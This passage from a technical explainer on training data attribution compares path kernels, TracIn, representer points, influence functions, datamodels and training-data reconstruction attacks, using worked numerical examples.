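Each integral, with its minus sign, is one training example's contribution. If the features don't change during training, k_t is constant and can be moved outside the integral, so the contribution is a fixed coefficient times a fixed similarity.

To get the same form for a deep network, Domingos defines the path kernel K(xᵢ, x) as the integral of k_t(xᵢ, x) over training. Dividing example i's contribution by K gives its coefficient, which is the negative of the average of the example's error signals over training, weighted by the similarity between xᵢ and x at each moment.

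However, this average depends on x. Suppose a training example has an error signal of −4 in the first half of training and −1 in the second. New input A is similar to the example only in the first half and new input B only in the second, and their total similarities to it are equal. The example's coefficient is then 4 for A and 1 for B. If the similarity is positive early in training and negative later, the total can be zero while the example's contribution is nonzero, so no coefficient exists.

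Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients depend on the new input, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) raises the same point and leaves open whether such models are kernel machines or something more general. This dependence is a serious problem for the claim in Domingos's title, because almost any function fits the formula if its coefficients can vary with the input. The sum of contributions is still valid, because it doesn't require splitting each contribution into a coefficient and a similarity.

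Domingos also argues that the result casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations, since they compare inputs using the gradients of a predefined function. This doesn't follow, because the gradients depend on the weights, which training changes. In the two-weight network, training changed the features of x = 1 from (1, 2) to (−1, 2).

### An exact version for real training steps

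Real training takes finite steps, so the integral is only approximate. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) corrects this and removes the dependence on the new input. The weights move in a straight line within each step. Bell and colleagues take the training examples' features at the start of that line, where the optimiser computed them, and average the new input's features along it.

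For example, let the two-weight network take one large step from (2, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1. The error signal on x = 1 is 4, so the step is −0.4 · (1, 2) and the new weights are (1.6, 0.2). The output on a new input, x = 3, falls from 6 to 0.96, a change of −5.04. The average features of x = 3 along the line are (1.8, 5.4), and

−0.4 · (1 × 1.8 + 2 × 5.4) = −5.04

Using the features of x = 3 at the start of the step, (3, 6), would give −6.

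In this version, an example's coefficient at each step is minus the learning rate times its error signal, and it does not depend on the new input. However, each step needs its own kernel. These kernels combine into one if each example's error signal stays constant throughout training. Bell and colleagues meet this condition by treating the logarithms of the predicted probabilities as the network's outputs. The standard classification loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1.

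All the coefficients are then equal, and the similarities now contain the information that the coefficients used to hold. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the network becomes confident, so a well-fitted example now has a short feature vector instead of a small error signal. The single kernel is mathematically simpler than the sum it replaces, but no better for attribution.

The representation also requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting the last layer's initial weights to zero. They tested the representation on a small network that sorted points into three clusters, and it matched the network's outputs to machine precision. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, they saved the weights after every training step and averaged the features at 200 points along each step. The match was poor when they used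 a single point per step, as in earlier approximations.

Even when the sum is exact, each training example's contribution depends on the path chosen between the old and new weights. Bell and colleagues note that changing the weights one at a time, instead of along a straight line, gives another valid kernel with the same outputs. Suppose the output on a new input is w₁w₂, and in one training step example A raises w₁ from 2 to 3 while example B raises w₂ from 1 to 2. The output rises from 2 to 6. Along the straight line, A contributes 1.5 and B contributes 2.5. If w₁ changes first, A contributes 1 and B contributes 3. If w₂ changes first, each contributes 2.

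### TracIn

TracIn turns the same sum into a practical tool, but explains the loss on a test example instead of the output. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* first defines an ideal version, which assumes training on one example at a time. An example's score is the total fall in the test loss over all the steps that used it, so all the scores add up exactly to the fall over the whole run.

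This requires knowing the test example during training. The paper therefore approximates the fall in each step by the learning rate times the inner product of the two loss gradients:

η∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′) = ηδδ′k_t(x, x′)

Here z is the training example and z′ is the test example. The right-hand side is the path-kernel term with one extra factor, the test example's error signal δ′, which converts a change in output into a change in loss.

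Most training runs save only occasional copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The usual form of TracIn adds up the terms at those checkpoints alone, assuming that each example occurs once between consecutive checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant between them. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls the ideal version's assumptions of single-example batches and plain gradient descent unrealistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

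The first-order approximation is less harmful than the use of checkpoints. In an MNIST experiment, the first-order estimate of the change in test loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the true change. The choice of checkpoints needs more care. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. In the two-weight network, an extreme case, the error is zero at the end of training, so using the final weights alone would give the training example a score of zero, although that example caused the whole change.

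In the paper's main test, the researchers changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and tried to find them by ranking the training images by each image's score on itself, computed from only the last layer. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. However, an image's score on itself is a sum of squared gradient lengths, so this test, like the earlier wrong-label test of representer points, mainly measures how well a method finds badly fitted images.

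Large gradients cause the same problem here as large coefficients do for representer points. Misclassified training examples ranked high for many different test examples, so the researchers removed them before presenting the ranked lists for text and ImageNet photographs. Some odd matches remained, such as broccoli and jackfruit, which appeared alongside a similar lizard among the images that most increased the loss on a photograph of a chameleon.

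### Training long past a perfect fit

The path-kernel sum requires features from the entire training run. For some classifiers, a formula that uses only the final features becomes accurate if training continues long after every example is classified correctly.

The result applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. The two-weight network is homogeneous with L = 2, since doubling both weights quadruples the output. ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no biases beyond the first layer.

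With the logistic loss, the weights grow without limit once the network classifies every example correctly, as in a linear model, and only their direction can converge. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), Lyu and Li related this process to finding the weights with the smallest norm that satisfy yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example, where the label yᵢ is 1 or −1. They proved that the network's margin, adjusted for the size of its weights, converges to the value at a stationary point of this problem. Ji and Telgarsky proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) that the direction of the weights also converges.

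At such a stationary point, after rescaling,

w = λ₁y₁φ(x₁) + … + λ_ny_nφ(x_n)

where φ gives the tangent features at w itself. No λᵢ is negative, and λᵢ is zero unless yᵢf(xᵢ) is exactly 1. Only the examples nearest the decision boundary appear in the sum, like the support vectors of a support vector machine.

The formula also splits predictions. For a homogeneous network, calculus gives w · φ(x) = L·f(x), so

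f(x) = (1/L)[λ₁y₁(φ(x₁) · φ(x)) + … + λ_ny_n(φ(x_n) · φ(x))]

The whole network's training problem can have many stationary points, unlike a support vector machine's. Retraining without an example whose λ is zero could therefore lead to a different stationary point.

Reaching the limit can take an extremely long time. Suppose the two-weight network starts at (2, 1) again and is trained with the logistic loss on a single positive example, x = 1. The weights grow while w₁² − w₂² stays at 3, so their direction approaches (1, 1), which is also the limiting direction of the tangent features. With a learning rate of 0.01, the ratio w₂/w₁ takes over 5 million steps to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and more than 10⁶⁰ steps to reach 0.99. If the weights start at (0.02, 0.01) instead, the ratio reaches 0.99 in about 420 steps.

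### Recovering training images from the weights

*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim et al., 2022) tests this formula by treating the training images as unknowns and searching for images and multipliers λᵢ that make the two sides match. If the formula were far from true for real networks, we would not expect this search to find actual training images.

The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and learned from 500 images to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, or odd from even digits in MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the equation has about 4.1 million entries, one per weight, while the 500 images contain about 1.5 million numbers. The search produced dozens of somewhat noisy images that closely resembled specific training images. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions were of images near the decision boundary. But at most three or four of the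 1,000 first-layer weight vectors looked like a training image, which is unsurprising if each vector is a sum of many images.

Haim and colleagues chose settings to suit the theory. They trained for a million passes over the data, started the first layer from very small weights, and penalised pixel values outside the valid range during the search. They ran the search 100 times with different settings and used the real training set to pick the best matches. Networks with standard initial weights gave poorer results, consistent with the slow convergence of the two-weight example, and the method failed on convolutional networks.

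*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim et al., 2023) removed several of these limits by adding weight decay to training. By the same argument as for a single layer, the weights at a stationary point are then a sum of tangent features for any differentiable loss. The network does not have to be homogeneous or start from small weights. The modified method recovered training images from a small convolutional network and from networks trained on regression losses. Images with larger errors were easier to recover, as expected when an example's coefficient in the sum is proportional to its error.

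When each was trained on 500 images, a ten-class network yielded 101 good reconstructions and a two-class network yielded 40. Buzaglo and colleagues also recovered some images from a wider network trained on 5,000 images. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that such attacks still work only on data sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly on simple networks. It uses the equation for the easier task of identifying which examples in a pool of candidates were in the training set.

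However, the images can be wrong even when the two sides match. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) shows that many other data sets satisfy the same equation. If two examples have the same label and activate the same ReLU neurons, one weighted average of them can replace both. For instance, (1, 0) and (0, 1) with multipliers of 1 contribute the same amount to the sum as (0.5, 0.5) with a multiplier of 2. One example can also be split into two, one on either side of it.

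In a two-layer network whose training inputs do not span the input space, the two halves can be arbitrarily far apart. At the stationary point, the first-layer weights lie in the span of the inputs, so moving an input in a direction orthogonal to that span changes none of the neurons' outputs. Refael and colleagues confirmed in experiments on CIFAR-10 that prior knowledge is important. When they shifted all the training images' pixel values by an amount the attacker did not know, the reconstructions got worse, and for a large shift they failed completely.

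The type of network also matters. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a two-layer linear network, the equation determines only one weighted sum of all the inputs. If each neuron instead cubes its input, or raises it to a higher power, the equation determines every example near the boundary, given unit-length inputs and enough neurons. Cubing requires at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons for d input features. Shen and colleagues call the required width moderate, but this minimum is 307,720 neurons for MNIST and about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10, far more than the 1,000 in the experiments.

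The reconstructions are therefore good evidence that the formula is accurate enough to use on small networks trained for a very long time. However, the formula's list of examples is not unique. Someone with the training set can compute a multiplier for each example, but the same weights are also an exact combination of gradients at images the network never saw.

### Theorems about the number of neurons

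Another group of results has a similar name but a different purpose. Parhi and Nowak (2022), in *What Kinds of Functions Do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, prove representer theorems for ReLU networks. For one hidden layer and N training examples, they choose among all functions in a large space by minimising a norm that is closely related to weight decay. At least one of the best functions has the form

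f(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁ · x − b₁) + … + v_KReLU(w_K · x − b_K) + c · x + c₀

with K no greater than N. They extend the theorem to deep networks, whose solutions have skip connections and weight matrices of limited rank.

The link to weight decay comes from rescaling. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights w and halving its output weight v leaves the function unchanged, so weight decay favours the scaling with the smallest penalty, where |v| = ‖w‖. For example, the penalty (v² + ‖w‖²)/2 is 8.5 when v = 4 and ‖w‖ = 1, but only 4 when both are 2. At the best scaling, a neuron's penalty is |v|‖w‖. Penalizing the sum of these products works like penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values in a linear model, which pushes many terms to zero, so a few neurons are enough.

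In *Vector-Valued Variation Spaces and Width Bounds for DNNs*, Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) study networks with several outputs. They show that weight decay favours solutions in which the outputs share neurons, and they derive tighter limits on how wide each layer of a deep network needs to be. These limits depend on how many dimensions the training data effectively occupy when entering and leaving the layer.

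In these theorems, each term is a neuron rather than a kernel centred on one training example, and the number of training examples, N, is only an upper bound on the number of neurons needed. Fitting ten thousand examples might take only five neurons, none of which corresponds to a particular example.

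## Whether a large contribution means the example mattered

Many sets of coefficients can produce the same trained weights, and each set divides a prediction among the training examples differently. In the regression example, the inputs are x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (1, 1, 0), and the trained weights are (1, 2, 0). If we add a third example, x₃ = x₁ + x₂ = (2, 1, 0), with a target of 4, the weights already fit it. Because x₁ + x₂ − x₃ = 0, adding any nonzero multiple of (1, 1, −1) to the coefficients leaves the weights unchanged but changes every example's contribution. The table gives four ways of dividing the prediction of 3 for the new input (1, 1, 5).

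| Coefficients | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Contribution of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 2, 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| −4/3, 5/3, 1/3 | −1.33 | 3.33 | 1 |
| −2, 1, 1 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| −3, 0, 2 | −3 | 0 | 6 |

The third example's share ranges from zero to twice the prediction. If n inputs span only d dimensions, there are n − d independent adjustments of this kind.

The training run determines which set of coefficients results. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero and uses all three examples at every step. The third output and target are always the sums of the first two, so the third error is the sum of the first two errors. Each coefficient adds up its example's errors, so the third coefficient is also the sum of the first two, which is true only in the second row. But if training fits x₁ and x₂ first and adds x₃ afterwards, no error remains on x₃, and its coefficient stays at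 zero. Both runs end with the same model, so nobody could tell from the weights which contributions are correct.

### Axioms for a score

A decomposition therefore needs a rule for choosing coefficients. Tsai and colleagues begin with their axioms. Besides efficiency and the rule that an example with no share in its own output gets none in any other, these are:

- **Symmetric zero.** If example A has no share in the output on B, then B has none in the output on A, provided each has some share in its own output.
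- **Symmetric cycle.** Take any loop of training examples and multiply each one's share in the output on the next. The product is the same in both directions around the loop.
- **Continuity.** A tiny change to the new input changes each share only slightly.
- **Irreducibility.** For any set of training examples, the table of their shares in each other's outputs has a determinant of at least zero.

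These axioms, apart from efficiency, imply that each share is a coefficient times a kernel. Tsai and colleagues state that the converse also holds, and call such scores generalized representers. The theorem does not specify which kernel or coefficients to use.

Some of the axioms are hard to justify without the theorem in mind. The symmetric cycle axiom holds whenever the attribution is a coefficient times a symmetric similarity, because going around a loop in either direction multiplies the same numbers. Tsai and colleagues compare the axiom to a conservation law, but someone who had not already chosen a kernel would have little reason to require it.

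The effects of removing examples can violate symmetric zero, the condition that if one example has no influence on another, the second has none on the first. Suppose a model starts from zero and takes one gradient step on A = (1, 0) and then one on B = (0.6, 0.8), each with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 1. The second step fits B exactly whether or not A came first, so removing A does not change the output on B, but removing B lowers the output on A from 1.24 to 1.

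The irreducibility axiom is too strict as written. Applied to a single example, it forbids a negative share in that example's own output. But the theorem allows negative coefficients, and in the two-example regression, x₁ has a coefficient of −1 and therefore a share of −1 in its own output. Requiring the determinant to have the same sign as the product of its diagonal entries would avoid this conflict with the theorem.

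### Three rules for the coefficients

Tsai and colleagues offer three ways to set the coefficients once someone has chosen a kernel.

The *surrogate derivative* extends the refit behind representer points to any kernel and takes the coefficients from the error signals that remain after the refit. In the three-example regression, the result approaches the second row of the table as the penalty becomes very weak.

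The *target derivative* skips the fit and uses the negative derivative of the training loss at the finished network as each example's coefficient. This takes little compute, but an example that the network fits perfectly gets a coefficient of zero, as all three examples in the regression would.

*Tracking* multiplies each error signal during training by the learning rate, divides it by the batch size, reverses its sign, and adds up the results. With fixed features, these sums are the coefficients of the dual form. Tsai and colleagues also apply tracking to networks whose features change, where the shares no longer sum exactly to the output.

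Several existing methods combine one of these rules with a particular kernel.

| Method | Coefficient | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points | Surrogate derivative | Inner product of last-layer features |
| Influence functions | Target derivative | Inner product of tangent features, corrected for curvature |
| TracIn | Target derivative at each checkpoint | Inner product of tangent features at that checkpoint |

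TracIn uses a new kernel at each checkpoint. It is therefore a sum of generalized representers, and usually not one itself.

### Two copies of one example

Even with a fixed rule for the coefficients, a large contribution can come from an example whose removal would hardly matter. Suppose a model has a single weight w and two identical training examples, each with x = 1 and y = 1. Training minimises

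½(w − 1)² + ½(w − 1)² + ½ · 0.1 · w²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(w − 1) + 0.1w = 0, so w = 2/2.1 = 0.952. Each example's coefficient is its remaining error divided by 0.1, which is 0.0476/0.1 = 0.476. On a new input of 1, the model predicts 0.952, and each copy contributes half of that.

Without one copy, the weight is 1/1.1 = 0.909. Removing an example that contributed 0.476 lowers the prediction by only 0.043, because the other copy's contribution rises to 0.909. Removing both lowers it by the full 0.952.

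Both numbers are correct. The equal shares of 0.476 might be used to divide royalties between two publishers of the same text, but predicting whether deleting one copy will change the model's behaviour requires the 0.043.

The Shapley value is meant to satisfy both by averaging an example's effect over every order in which the examples could join the training set. In the one-weight model, a copy adds 0.909 if it comes first and 0.043 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is also 0.476. The values agree because the copies are symmetric. In the first regression example, x₁ contributed 4 and x₂ contributed 5 to a prediction of 9. The model predicts 8 when trained on x₁ alone and 7.5 when trained on x₂ alone, so the Shapley values are 4.75 for x₁ and 4.25 for x₂, which reverses their ranking.

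*Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, notes that exact Shapley values would require a training run for every subset of the data. Practical methods instead add up leave-one-out effects. For the two copies, this sum is 0.087, less than a tenth of the true effect.

### What the inverse Hessian changes

Influence functions estimate a leave-one-out effect without retraining. For ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared-norm penalty, the derivation takes a few lines.

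Give example i a weight of 1 + ε in the training objective, so that ε = −1 removes it. Write rᵢ for its target minus its current prediction. At the minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero:

(w · x₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + (w · x_n − y_n)x_n + λw + ε(w · xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H(dw/dε) = rᵢxᵢ, where H = x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ + λI

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective. Multiplying by its inverse shows how fast the weights move as example i gains weight. The estimated drop in the prediction on a new input x when example i is removed is therefore

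rᵢ(xᵢᵀH⁻¹x)

The example's contribution, from the stationarity condition, is

rᵢ(xᵢᵀx)/λ

The contribution and the influence function use the same error, but the contribution has 1/λ where the influence function has H⁻¹. The contribution therefore includes the curvature from the penalty but not the curvature from the data, which reflects how well the other examples can make up for a missing one. Along a direction where the training inputs have a total squared length of s, H⁻¹ divides by s + λ instead of λ. The two copies have s = 2 and λ = 0.1, so the influence function is 1/21 of the contribution.

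The influence function is still an approximation, because it extends a straight line from a tiny change in weight to complete removal. For ridge regression, the exact effect is

rᵢ(xᵢᵀH⁻¹x)/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

The leverage hᵢ measures how strongly an example pulls the model towards its own target. The table compares all three quantities for different numbers of copies of the example x = 1, y = 1.

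| Copies | Contribution of one copy | Influence function | True effect of removing one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.476 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.00098 | 0.00109 |

For a single example, the contribution is exactly right and the influence function is 11 times too small. With ten copies of the example, the influence function is 10% too small and the contribution is 91 times too large. Leverages sum to at most the number of weights, so when examples greatly outnumber weights, the average leverage is small and influence functions work well. In an overparameterised model with a weak penalty, leverages can be close to 1, which makes the influence-function estimates far too small.

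The exact leave-one-out effect is also a coefficient, rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), times a kernel, xᵢᵀH⁻¹x, so it has the form that Tsai and colleagues' theorem requires. The only condition it fails is efficiency, because leave-one-out effects generally don't sum to the prediction.

The meaning of an influence function is less clear in deep networks, because retraining can lead to a different minimum. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recounts a finding by Juhan Bae and colleagues that influence functions, as computed in practice, can track a different quantity from leave-one-out retraining. That quantity is roughly how the finished network would respond to a change in one example's weight if a penalty kept the network close to its current state. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives influence functions without assuming a convex loss, as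 a limit of differentiating through the training steps.

### Removing the highest-ranked examples

A deletion test directly measures whether highly ranked examples matter. In 2023, Tsai and colleagues used each method to rank training examples by how much they harmed a prediction. They removed the most harmful examples, up to 10% of the training set in steps of 2%, retrained the network each time, and averaged the rise in the prediction score. Larger numbers in the table are better.

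| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer kernel, tracking | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Influence kernel, tracking | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Tangent features, tracking | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
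| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The first two rows use the same kind of similarity and differ only in their coefficients. Tracking raises the score on every data set and more than triples it for toxic comments, so much of the weakness of representer points in this test comes from their coefficients, not the last layer.

The surrogate derivative also came last when Tsai and colleagues held the kernel fixed. With tangent features from the finished network, it scored 2.27 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.81 for the target derivative and 3.26 for tracking. Only the surrogate derivative gives shares that sum exactly to a fitted model's output, so an exact sum was no advantage here. Tsai and colleagues suggest that gradients carry less information once the loss has levelled off.

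The choice of kernel also affected the scores. With tracked coefficients, tangent features from an untrained network scored 1.35 on CIFAR-10, and those from the trained network scored 3.26. Influence functions scored low on text because the researchers used only the last layer, as the models had too many weights for the full calculation.

These results come from small models on easy tasks. Each network had three layers and separated only two classes. The image networks had about 95,000 weights and the text networks about 1.6 million. The averages are more reliable than in most such tests, since they cover 500 predictions for each image data set and 2,000 for each text data set. Even so, the 95% intervals for the two best methods on CIFAR-10 overlap.

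Each training set had about 12,000 examples, so even the smallest deletion removed around 240. A method can do well on such a test and still be wrong about single examples. In the one-weight model, removing any one of the ten copies barely changes the prediction, so a perfect leave-one-out ranking would place them low. But removing all ten would reduce the prediction from 0.99 to zero. Contributions may do relatively well in group deletions because every copy is assigned a share of the prediction.

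A common shortcut in data selection is to score each example separately, with representer points or another method, and keep the *m* with the highest scores. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) proposes a framework to replace it.

### Predicting the results of retraining

Other evaluations remove random groups of training examples and check whether a method can predict how the model's output changes. Li and colleagues used one of these, the linear datamodeling score, to compare LoRIF with other methods. It is the rank correlation, across random subsets of the training data, between the sum of a method's scores for the examples in a subset and the output of a model trained on that subset.

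The name comes from datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, they train many models on random subsets of the training data and fit a linear regression that predicts the output based on which examples were present. Each regression coefficient estimates one example's influence. TRAK takes less compute and uses far fewer models. It replaces the network with a linear approximation, compresses the tangent features with random matrices, and averages over several trained models. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK applies an approximate leave-one-out formula to the linear model.

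A datamodel's coefficients depend on how much data the subsets leave out. If each copy in the two-copy example has a 50% chance of being present, each gets a coefficient of 0.476, the same as its contribution. If each has a 99% chance, the coefficient is about 0.05, close to the leave-one-out effect.

In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few benchmarks that include representer points. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network on 5,000 MNIST digits. They then retrained each model 5,000 times, leaving out a different digit each time, and also trained 50 models of each kind on random halves of the data for the datamodeling score.

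On logistic regression, representer points did better than chance on both measures, but the best influence functions did much better. On neural networks, representer points did no better than chance on either. No method predicted the leave-one-out effects for the neural network, possibly because removing one of 5,000 digits changes the network less than random variation between training runs does. On larger image, music and text models, only TRAK had clearly positive datamodeling scores, and it needed several trained models to get them.

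Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, also tested representer points, but on untrained networks. Representer points performed close to chance, worse than TRAK, TracIn and influence functions. This is weak evidence of how representer points perform in normal use, because an untrained network has random features and its last layer is not at a stationary point.

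A second result from that paper is more troubling for the evaluation itself. Zhang and colleagues used TRAK to attribute the outputs of GPT-2 models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The datamodeling score was 0.182 when they computed attributions from the original GPT-2, before fine-tuning, and 0.161 when they used the fine-tuned model. A method can therefore do as well on this measure without using the model it is supposed to explain. Zhang and colleagues point out that the measure describes a type of model and training procedure, not one particular trained model.

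### One model or the average of many

The random initial weights and the random order of the examples affect attribution scores as well as predictions. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK give inconsistent scores when the data are reshuffled.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond by attributing the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. A training example might make a model's output much less predictable without changing its average, and a method that tracks only the average would miss this effect.

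In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) take the opposite approach and explain one specific model. They split the error in predicting a retrained model's output into two parts. The first is the difference between the prediction and the average output over many runs, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variation between runs, which no method can predict from the data. They eliminate the second part by fixing the initial weights, the order of the examples and every other random choice. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

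Their method gives every training example a weight, initially 1, and computes the derivative of the final output with respect to each weight. It works backwards through the training run, calculating at each step how a small change in the weights of the examples used there would have affected the final output through all the later steps. This is an influence function without the usual approximations to the Hessian or the assumption that training reached a minimum.

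Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random groups of training examples and retraining. With 1% of the examples removed, its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the true losses for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, because a straight-line estimate gets worse further from the original training set.

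This is strong evidence that researchers can predict the effect of random removals, but a random removal rarely removes an example along with all its substitutes. If a method removes 1% of the data at random, both copies of a duplicated example disappear about once in 10,000 removals. In the two-copy model, the exact derivative is 0.023 per copy, which predicts a drop of about 0.05 if both are removed, but the true drop is 0.952. Removing the top-ranked examples is more likely to remove an example and its substitutes together.

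The method also requires the output to change smoothly as the examples' weights change, and many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. One workaround is to begin the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but that leaves out the effect of the earlier steps.

Another limit is that explaining each prediction takes three to five times as long as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the total time by explaining combinations of predictions. One backward pass can compute the influence of every training example on any weighted sum of test outputs. The method does this for fewer sums than there are test outputs, then uses the results to estimate each example's influence on each output.

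They tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, removing 1% of the training data. A separate pass for every image gave a datamodeling score of 0.91. Their best method scored 0.45 with 100 passes, compared with 0.36 for random combinations. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, separate passes scored above 0.99, their best method 0.55 and random combinations 0.45.

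A companion method from the same paper reproduced the table of influences much more closely but predicted retraining less well. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.78 for the better predictor, but its datamodeling score was only 0.34. Test images with large influences dominate the error, while the datamodeling score counts every test image equally, so a table with low error can still give poor rankings for many individual predictions.

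### Repeated facts in language models

Large training sets often state the same fact in many documents, which creates the duplicate problem on a larger scale. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied this by fine-tuning the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. One task taught the model new functions, each of which always returns the same value. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew exactly which documents had taught each one. For a fact stated in N documents, they counted how many of those documents were among the N that an attribution method ranked highest.

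When each fact had one document, TRAK found about 90% of the documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%. The share found by EK-FAC, a version of influence functions for large models, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the test question reduced TRAK's result to nearly zero.

According to Yu and colleagues, part of the problem is that well-fitted examples produce small error signals. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the standard loss contains a factor of 1 − p, so a token that states the fact may contribute very little because the model has learned it well.

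They removed this factor by using a different loss, the negative log-odds of the correct token. They also averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, so that irrelevant words could not dilute the score. For the inner product of gradients, in the setting with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents, the results were:

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 1% | 30% |
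| Negative log-odds | 35% | 100% |

A method does well on the test by finding every document that states a given fact. But removing one of 50 such documents would probably change little, so a low score for each might be an accurate estimate of its leave-one-out effect. The new loss does help with prediction as well as retrieval, since it also improved results by up to 4.9 times in a retraining test on an existing benchmark of factual questions.

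Keyword search did well throughout the invented-fact tests because the names of the functions and the attributes in the rules were distinctive. Comparing the model's final representations did badly.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) used a smaller deletion test. For four passages, the researchers removed the 20, 50 or 100 training examples that each attribution method ranked highest, at most 0.6% of the training set, and retrained a language model from scratch. Removing the examples chosen by the paper's own method raised the loss on the passages more than removing those chosen by keyword search or two other methods. Four passages are too few to rank the methods in general, but the test does measure how removing small groups of examples affects a retrained language model.

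### Whether the examples help people

An example can be useful to a person even if removing it would not change the model. A doctor might want to see past cases like the current patient, whether or not those cases shaped the prediction. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in favour of examples, but those studies concern example-based explanations in general, not representer points.

Poché and colleagues also describe ways in which examples can mislead. A person shown two red, round objects may think the model matched them by colour when it used shape. An example can also be confusing if the model assigns it to a different class from the new input. Lists of representer points routinely include such examples, because inhibitory examples come from other classes.

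People can prefer examples without understanding the model better after seeing them. A more informative study would show people the examples with the largest contributions and ask them to predict the model's answers on other inputs, or to identify which training examples to remove to correct a mistake. It would need a comparison group that saw similar examples chosen without the model, since those may be just as convincing.
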